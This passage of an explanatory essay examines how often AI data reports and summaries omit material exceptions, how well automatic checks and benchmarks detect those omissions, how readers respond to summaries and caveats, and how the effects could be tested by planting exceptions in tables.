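An organisation that runs every report through a check will want to know how far it can trust the reports that pass. That depends on how common omissions are to begin with, as well as on the check. Nobody has a reliable figure for data reports, so suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of them have a material omission. If *b* is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of passed reports that are still flawed is

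*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

With the pipeline's rates from Fox and colleagues, 1,000 reports would turn out like this:

1. There are 300 reports with a material omission and 700 without.
2. The check finds 24.6% of the 300, which is 74, and misses 226.
3. It wrongly flags 2.7% of the 700, which is 19, and passes 681.
4. In total 907 reports pass, and 226 of them, or about 25%, have a material omission.

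A pass lowers the chance of an omission only from 30% to 25%. A flag is much more informative, since 74 of the 93 flagged reports have an omission. Labeling the other 907 "not flagged" would be safer than labeling them "passed".

The next table repeats the calculation with the single long prompt and with the rates Fox and colleagues got when they ran the pipeline on 261 real notes written by commercial AI scribes.

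| Check | Omissions found | Sound reports flagged | Omissions missed | Passed reports still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, constructed notes | 74 | 19 | 226 | 25% |
| Single long prompt, constructed notes | 111 | 43 | 189 | 22% |
| Pipeline, real notes | 155 | 157 | 145 | 21% |

On the real notes, the pipeline's detection rate rose to 51.7% and its false-alarm rate to 22.4%, so half of its flags in this example would be wrong. Some of those false alarms may have been omissions that earlier reviewers had missed. The single long prompt flagged 44% of the real notes that reviewers had cleared, and Fox and colleagues had to reset its threshold before it was usable.

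A check with the pipeline's original false-alarm rate would have to find 88% of omissions for a report that passes to have only a 5% chance of containing one. All of these rates come from clinical notes, and a check on data reports could do better or worse.

### Do insight benchmarks give credit for scope?

Developers often compare data agents on "insight discovery" benchmarks, in which the agent gets a table and a goal and reports what it finds. InsightEval, by Zhu and colleagues, is a corrected and enlarged version of InsightBench, one of the best-known of these benchmarks. It has 100 tables, with ten reference findings for each. A high score could mean that an agent reports who a finding applies to, or only that it gets the main finding right.

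Zhu and colleagues say that InsightBench counts how many of the reference findings the agent's findings match. False findings cost the agent nothing. Their own benchmark also penalises findings that match no reference. It compares every reference finding *g* with every finding *i* from the agent, using a similarity score *S*, and calculates

- recall: for each *g*, take the highest *S* with any *i*, then average over the reference findings
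- precision: for each *i*, take the highest *S* with any *g*, then average over the agent's findings.

Neither part scores scope conditions separately. A report that never mentions age can get full marks for the reference finding "earnings rose by £20 on average". If one of the ten reference findings is about the older participants, a report that leaves them out loses at most a tenth of the recall score.

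One of the two similarity measures, ROUGE-1, counts shared words, so it can score an answer that names the wrong group above one that names no group. Suppose the reference is "Weekly earnings rose by £30 among participants under 50". In a common version of the measure, an answer that leaves out the last four words scores 0.71. An answer that says "over 50" instead of "under 50" scores 0.89, because it has eight of the nine words right. The other measure averages two LLM judges' scores and would probably catch this mistake. But Zhu and colleagues don't print the judges' instructions, so it isn't clear how much a missing or wrong group lowers that score.

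InsightEval tries to test for more than headline findings by including at least one question per table about data quality and one about unexpected patterns or anomalies. But this can go wrong, as in a worked example where the table lists employees and their managers. One question is about how complete the records are, yet its reference finding is that one IT manager has 76 staff and another has 25, which doesn't answer the question. Five of the ten reference findings repeat that comparison, so an agent could match half the list by reporting it once.

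The agent in this example did notice a gap in the data, since about 2% of IT employees had no manager on record. That finding matched nothing in the reference list and counted against its precision. (A separate novelty score can give credit for such a finding if two out of three language models judge it correct.)

The reference findings for another table, of IT support tickets, contradict each other. One is that a particular caller raised far more tickets than anyone else, and another is that every caller raised exactly 125. An agent could get credit for reporting either finding.

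Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their reference lists can't be complete. The benchmarks are useful for comparing how many relevant findings agents produce, but a high score is weak evidence that an agent will mention an exception. DiscRun-Bench comes closer to testing for this because it scores the caveats separately from the data.

### Planting an exception

A more direct test is to plant an exception in a table. The tester then knows what the report should mention and can check for it with a closed question, as in the pipeline for clinical notes. For the training course, the test could go as follows.

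**1. The test starts with the twin, a table that has no exception.** It contains 1,000 invented participants, 900 of them under 50, and both age groups gain an average of £20 a week.

**2. A tester can plant an exception of known size in a copy of the data.** Adding £10 to every younger participant's change and subtracting £90 from every older participant's leaves the overall average at £20, but the younger group now gains £30 on average and the older group loses £70. An agent that reports only the average will write the same sentence about the original and the copy.

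The exception has to be large enough for a competent analyst to find. If individual changes have a standard deviation of £150, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

150 × √(1/900 + 1/100) = £16,

and the planted difference of £100 is about six times that. With a standard deviation of £1,000, the standard error would be £105. A careful agent could then be right to leave the difference out, since reporting every gap of that kind would produce many false subgroup findings.

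**3. The test should include many different pairs.** If the older group always does worse, an agent can pass by assuming this. The exception should sometimes be in a region or a job type, and sometimes favour the group that people would expect to do worse. Other pairs can test whether the agent reports unusual records, for example with an entry of £9,000 in one table and £173 in the other.

**4. The question should be open.** "What are the main findings?" is close to what a busy user would type. The instructions shouldn't mention groups, outliers or caveats, and the agent should start each table with no memory of the others.

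**5. Score the group, the direction and the size separately.** A vague warning then can't earn the same marks as a useful one.

| Sentence in the report | Group | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Results may vary between participants." | No | No | No |
| "Results differed for participants aged 50 or over." | Yes | No | No |
| "Earnings fell among participants aged 50 or over." | Yes | Yes | No |
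| "Earnings fell by £70 among participants aged 50 or over." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An LLM judge can do the scoring because it only has to look for something specific. A person should still check a sample. The judge should score the summary separately from the full report.

**6. Count false alarms on the twins.** If the agent says that older participants lost money when the two groups did equally well, that is a false alarm. This step catches agents that add a stock caveat to every report.

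A tester can repeat the request with more specific hints. The second request could add "check whether the result holds for every group", and a third could name a variable to check, such as age. Comparing the answers, along with the agent's saved code and output, helps to show whether the agent didn't look for an exception to the overall result, couldn't find one, or found one and left it out.

A test with few pairs gives imprecise rates. If an agent reports 12 of 20 planted exceptions, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If it reports 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 69%. An agent with no false alarms on 20 twins could have a false-alarm rate as high as 16%. The 2.7% rate for clinical notes comes from three flags on 112 clean notes, so the true rate could be as high as 7.6%.

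### Real data have no complete list of exceptions

The test can measure how often an agent reports the kinds of exception that somebody planted, but not what share of the exceptions in a company's own tables it reports, because nobody has a full list of those. Having experts write one doesn't solve the problem, as the reference findings in InsightEval illustrate.

A tester could plant an exception in a real table, which would keep the mess of real data. This would give a detection rate for that exception but no false-alarm rate, because the tester has no matching table known to be free of exceptions. If the agent also reports that earnings fell in one region, for example, that may be a real pattern the tester didn't know about.

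The number of reports judged flawed depends on how strict the reviewers are. In Fox and colleagues' census of real clinical notes, changing the standard moved the share of notes with something worth reporting from 27.8% to 96.5%. Planting a £100 difference avoids this problem only because the tester has already decided that the difference matters.

Real problems also occur together. Each constructed note had one flaw, and Fox and colleagues say their results don't show what happens when several interact. An agent might catch the typing error or the older group's losses when only one is present, but miss both when they occur together, because they almost cancel out in the original course data.

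Testers can also plant only the exceptions they think of. An agent could find every planted age gap and still overlook a group of imputed values or another pattern that nobody thought to test. A low detection rate is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. If an agent misses large, simple exceptions in tidy tables, it will probably miss similar ones in real data, and its users should ask for the important breakdowns themselves.

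## Whether readers notice what is missing

Automatic checks miss many omissions, so readers often have to catch them. A city official who gets the £20 report could ask how the older participants did, but research on how people treat missing information suggests that many officials wouldn't.

### Judging from what is on the page

People tend to judge from the information in front of them and give too little weight to what is absent, a habit psychologists call omission neglect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) demonstrated it in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch of the full diagram, and others did the same with a diagram that left out three of the named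 branches.

Cars still have ignition trouble when it is left off the diagram, so the second group should have counted the missing failures under "all other problems". The first group had given that branch 7.8% and the three missing branches 39.0%, so the second group should have given it about 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%. Another group, whose diagram lacked a different three branches, should have given "all other problems" 61.1% and gave it 22.7%.

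The participants presumably knew that cars have ignition systems and batteries, so they had the missing information and didn't use it. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what the diagram had left out.

Most data reports have nothing like the diagram's branch for everything else. A course report that breaks earnings down by sex and region but not by age may be riskier than one with no breakdown, because it looks as though somebody has already checked the groups.

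### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested readers who had good reason to be careful. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained planted faults, some false statements and others omissions.

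According to a digest by epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the faults. The other five to seven, or 25% to 35%, dealt with them adequately. This fits the quarter to a third that Fox and colleagues cite for both omissions and errors.

The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. If these ranges apply to each of the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent a given draft unedited, and roughly another four to eight edited it but left the fault in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that somebody checked it for omissions. Most of the physicians (75%) considered the drafts safe.

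The sample was small, so if five out of 20 physicians catch a fault, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. The comparison between omissions and errors is even less reliable because it uses only four flawed drafts, with at most three of either kind. One unusually obvious omission could make the two rates look equal.

It was also a simulation, and doctors treat drafts differently at work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 other studies, seven of them in live medical-records systems. In three live pilots, clinicians used an average of no more than 20% of the drafts, and in one of these they used only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. Examples from another live study showed physicians keeping a draft's pleasantries but rewriting its substance. So the 35% to 45% figure can't be used to predict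 how many flawed messages reach patients. It may be closer to the rate when someone has to handle every draft in a queue, which is how many organisations would use automated data reports.

### Why doctors and LLM judges miss different things

The physicians missed both kinds of fault about equally, so Fox and colleagues cautiously conclude that machine judges are especially likely to miss omissions, and that this is not true of reviewing in general.

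One possible reason for the difference is that doctors know what a good reply contains. A doctor who has answered hundreds of messages about chest pain expects a reply to mention when to call an ambulance, and may notice if it doesn't. An LLM judge was probably trained on plenty of such advice too, but asking it an open-ended question about whether anything is missing doesn't reliably make it compare the draft with what it has learned.

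Inattention could also produce equal rates. A physician who skims a draft will overlook a wrong dose as easily as a missing warning. If most of the physicians skimmed, the experiment shows little about which kind of fault is harder to see, and it doesn't contradict omission neglect. The large share of unedited drafts is consistent with skimming, though a careful reader who saw nothing wrong would also have left the draft unchanged.

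These explanations call for different remedies. Slower reading would help a doctor who skims, but a doctor who reads carefully without considering what is missing needs something to compare the draft with.

Either way, an organisation shouldn't replace its human reviewers with an LLM judge and expect it to catch the same omissions. Using both would help, but perhaps not enough. If a person catches 30% of omissions and an automatic check catches 25%, and the two are unrelated, together they catch

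1 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 48%.

Readers of data reports may well be worse at noticing what is missing than the physicians, who answer similar messages every day. A city official may see only one report on a training course and not know what such a report normally includes.

### Summaries that change people's minds

Other experiments have measured how far AI summaries sway people. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants gave their attitude to each product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. They did this three times:

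1. after reading the product description
2. after also reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews
3. after reading whichever of the two they hadn't yet seen.

The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make matching positive and negative versions. They measured a source's influence as the change in a participant's rating immediately after the source appeared.

On average, the summaries moved ratings about 0.6 points towards their verdict. A summary had much more effect when it came before the reviews than when it came after them, while the reviews had about the same effect either way. When the two sources conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews.

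Participants also ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although the summary had influenced their rating more in about 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues use the term "unrecognized reliance" for cases in which the summary had more influence but the participant credited the reviews. They give nearly the same percentages for these cases alone, so the total share in which the summary had more influence may be higher.

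That conclusion comes from an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and it may be too strong. Suppose a glowing summary raises a participant's rating from 3 to 5, and four glowing reviews follow. The rating can't go higher, so the reviews count as having no influence. But the participant may have trusted the 5 only after reading the reviews, and could reasonably call them more helpful than the summary. The way influence is measured probably creates some of the gap between influence and ranking.

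*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 2,004 people. Participants saw a mock page of search results on one of several debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and the control group's pages had none. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries stressing harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries stressing benefits had no clear effect on either.

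### Being influenced is different from missing an omission

Neither experiment tested whether people noticed that a summary had left something out. The official might warm to the training course after reading about the £20 and still notice that there is no age breakdown and ask for one before approving it. Another might notice the same gap, mean to ask about it, and approve the course anyway because the deadline is that afternoon.

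People read summaries to learn something, and an accurate, complete summary should change some minds, so a summary's influence on readers isn't a fault in itself.

Wang and colleagues let participants say in their own words, after each product, whether they had all the information they needed. When the summary and the reviews agreed, participants saw opinions from only one side, because the reviews were either all good or all bad. Yet they felt they had enough information in 89.3% of those cases, compared with 80.6% when the sources conflicted, so one-sided information seems to have felt more complete than a mixture.

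Some participants noticed the gap. People who had seen only positive reviews asked for negative ones, and vice versa, and some wanted to see how the ratings were distributed. But the researchers had to classify the answers by hand, and people don't need much information to feel they have "enough" to choose a dog leash for a hypothetical friend. They might ask for more before spending a city's training budget.

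Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and others in which AI summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced, much as the £20 average hides the split between age groups.

### Access to the source

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reading the reviews could still change an opinion that participants had formed from the summary, which is good evidence that seeing the source helps. But the researchers put the reviews on the screen, so participants didn't have to look for them. Outside an experiment, many people never look at the source. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center report that people are less likely to click on links when Google shows an AI summary.

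A table is also much harder to use than four short reviews. An official could scroll through all 1,000 rows of the course data and see nothing unusual, because the older participants' losses show up only after someone groups the rows by age. For most readers, access to the source will help only if it includes a ready-made breakdown. The participants who wanted a distribution of ratings were asking for something similar.

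### Knowing the subject, and knowing the source

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten scientists evaluated a system that answers questions about research papers. Each scientist asked about three of their own papers. Reading the answers without guidance, eight noticed that an answer had missed a paper's main point, eight noticed missing details, and four noticed that an answer had ignored a whole relevant section.

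These readers could compare each answer with a paper they already knew well. One of them worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely wouldn't know when an answer had ignored an important part of it. The system used Mixtral, a fairly small model from 2023, so the number of faults isn't a guide to current systems. But the worry applies to any system, because a better model may omit less without making the remaining omissions easier to notice.

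Knowing a subject in general seems to protect readers less than knowing the particular source. The mechanics knew cars well and still neglected the missing branches. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a summary of a topic's benefits swayed people less if they knew more about the topic, but familiarity didn't significantly reduce the effect of a summary of harms on their attitudes. An expert on adult education might be quicker than most to ask about age, but couldn't tell from the £20 that older participants lost money.

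### Asking "for whom?"

After the unguided reading, Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave the scientists a list of questions about known kinds of faults. The table shows how many scientists identified some of these faults at each stage.

| Fault | Without the questions | With the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Missing references | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
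| Ignored a whole section | 4 | 1 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |

The second column seems to count only faults that a scientist hadn't already pointed out, which would explain why some of its numbers are lower. The questions helped most with invented citations, which are additions rather than omissions. The paper's text lists only five scientists, not eight, who found these with the questions. The questions also turned up a few more omissions, but the scientists had already noticed many of the largest ones.

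The study had no comparison group that reread the answers without the questions, so some of the newly found faults may have come from the second reading. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also don't report how often the questions led someone to see a fault that wasn't there.

An experiment by Li and others on predicting diabetes, which Wang and colleagues cite, also provides evidence that prompts can help. Combining explanations of the AI's advice with guided reflection reduced people's overreliance on the advice and made their decisions more accurate. Because the two were combined, it is hard to credit the improvement to reflection alone.

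None of these experiments tested the question "for whom?", but there are reasons to prefer it to "is anything missing?" It points to a particular kind of gap, and readers can ask it about one sentence at a time without knowing anything about the data. For "Weekly earnings rose by £20 on average", the answer is "all 1,000 participants together", which leads readers to ask who they were. The question won't help with the £9,000 entry, which needs a different one, such as "how much does this depend on a few records?"

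### Putting the caveat next to the finding

Both experiments on summaries suggest that position matters. In Wang and colleagues' study, the summary had most of its effect when it came first. Xu and colleagues found that a summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, although the difference was only 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations and did not extend to intentions or support for policies. If a reader forms an opinion from the first sentence, a caveat in that sentence can help form the opinion instead of having to change it on the second page.

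This evidence is indirect, because the researchers moved whole summaries rather than caveats. Putting the caveat in the same sentence as the main finding also has a practical advantage, since somebody who copies the finding into an email will probably copy the caveat too.

The wording of a caveat may affect whether readers take it seriously. Govers and others found that people conformed more to the majority view when they were shown what percentage of commenters agreed. A caveat such as "90% of participants were in the group that gained" might likewise encourage an official to dismiss the other 10% as too few to matter. "Earnings fell by £70 among participants aged 50 or over" is safer for a city that plans to enrol that age group.

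### The cost of too many warnings

If designers add every caveat the software can find, readers may ignore many of them. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of the research, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

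Many of those decisions were probably right, since an alert can be correct and still irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant alerts a day may dismiss the important one out of habit. This is usually called alert fatigue.

Similarly, adding caveats to a list could make readers less likely to see the important one, even if every caveat is true. Suppose only one note under a finding is material, and a reader stops after the first five. The reader will see it if there are five notes, but has only a 25% chance of seeing it if there are 20 in random order.

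Listing the most important caveats first would solve this if the software had information about the reader's decision. Otherwise, a reasonable compromise is to include one or two caveats that would matter to most readers in the finding itself and link to the rest. The full list is useful to an auditor or a reader making an unusual decision, but publishing it doesn't prove that readers were warned.

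### An experiment with data reports

None of these experiments had people make decisions from a data report that left out a subgroup or an outlier. The training course could be the subject of such an experiment. People whose jobs involve commissioning training would each read one of five versions of a report on the course, then decide whether to offer the course to 1,000 people aged 50 or over.

| Version | What the report contains | What else the reader gets |
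|---|---|---|
| Plain | The £20 average | Nothing |
| Source | The £20 average | The table of participants |
| Question | The £20 average | A prompt to ask whom the result applies to |
| Beside | The £20 average and the age split in one sentence | Nothing |
| Buried | The £20 average, with the age split eighth in a list of ten notes | Nothing |

Before deciding whether to approve the course, readers could request any further information in their own words. The experimenters would record whether each reader asked for results by age, to measure noticing, and whether the reader approved the course, to measure the effect on the decision. Readers of the plain version cannot know that older participants lost money, so they can only show that they noticed the gap by asking for those results.

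Afterwards, everyone would see the age split and could change their decision. If hardly anyone changed it, the caveat wasn't material to these readers, and failing to ask for it did no harm.

With about 160 people per version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who ask about age. A sixth group should get the £20 average with a table in which both age groups gained equally. If this group turns down the course as often as the readers whose table contains the age gap, access to the data has only made people more suspicious.

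A second experiment could use the £9,000 entry. Readers would play the funder who wants an average gain of at least £15 a week, and the experimenters would record who asks about the largest entries or requests the median. The first experiment's results might not apply here, because someone planning a course for older workers has an obvious reason to ask about age, but the funder has no obvious reason to look for a typing error.
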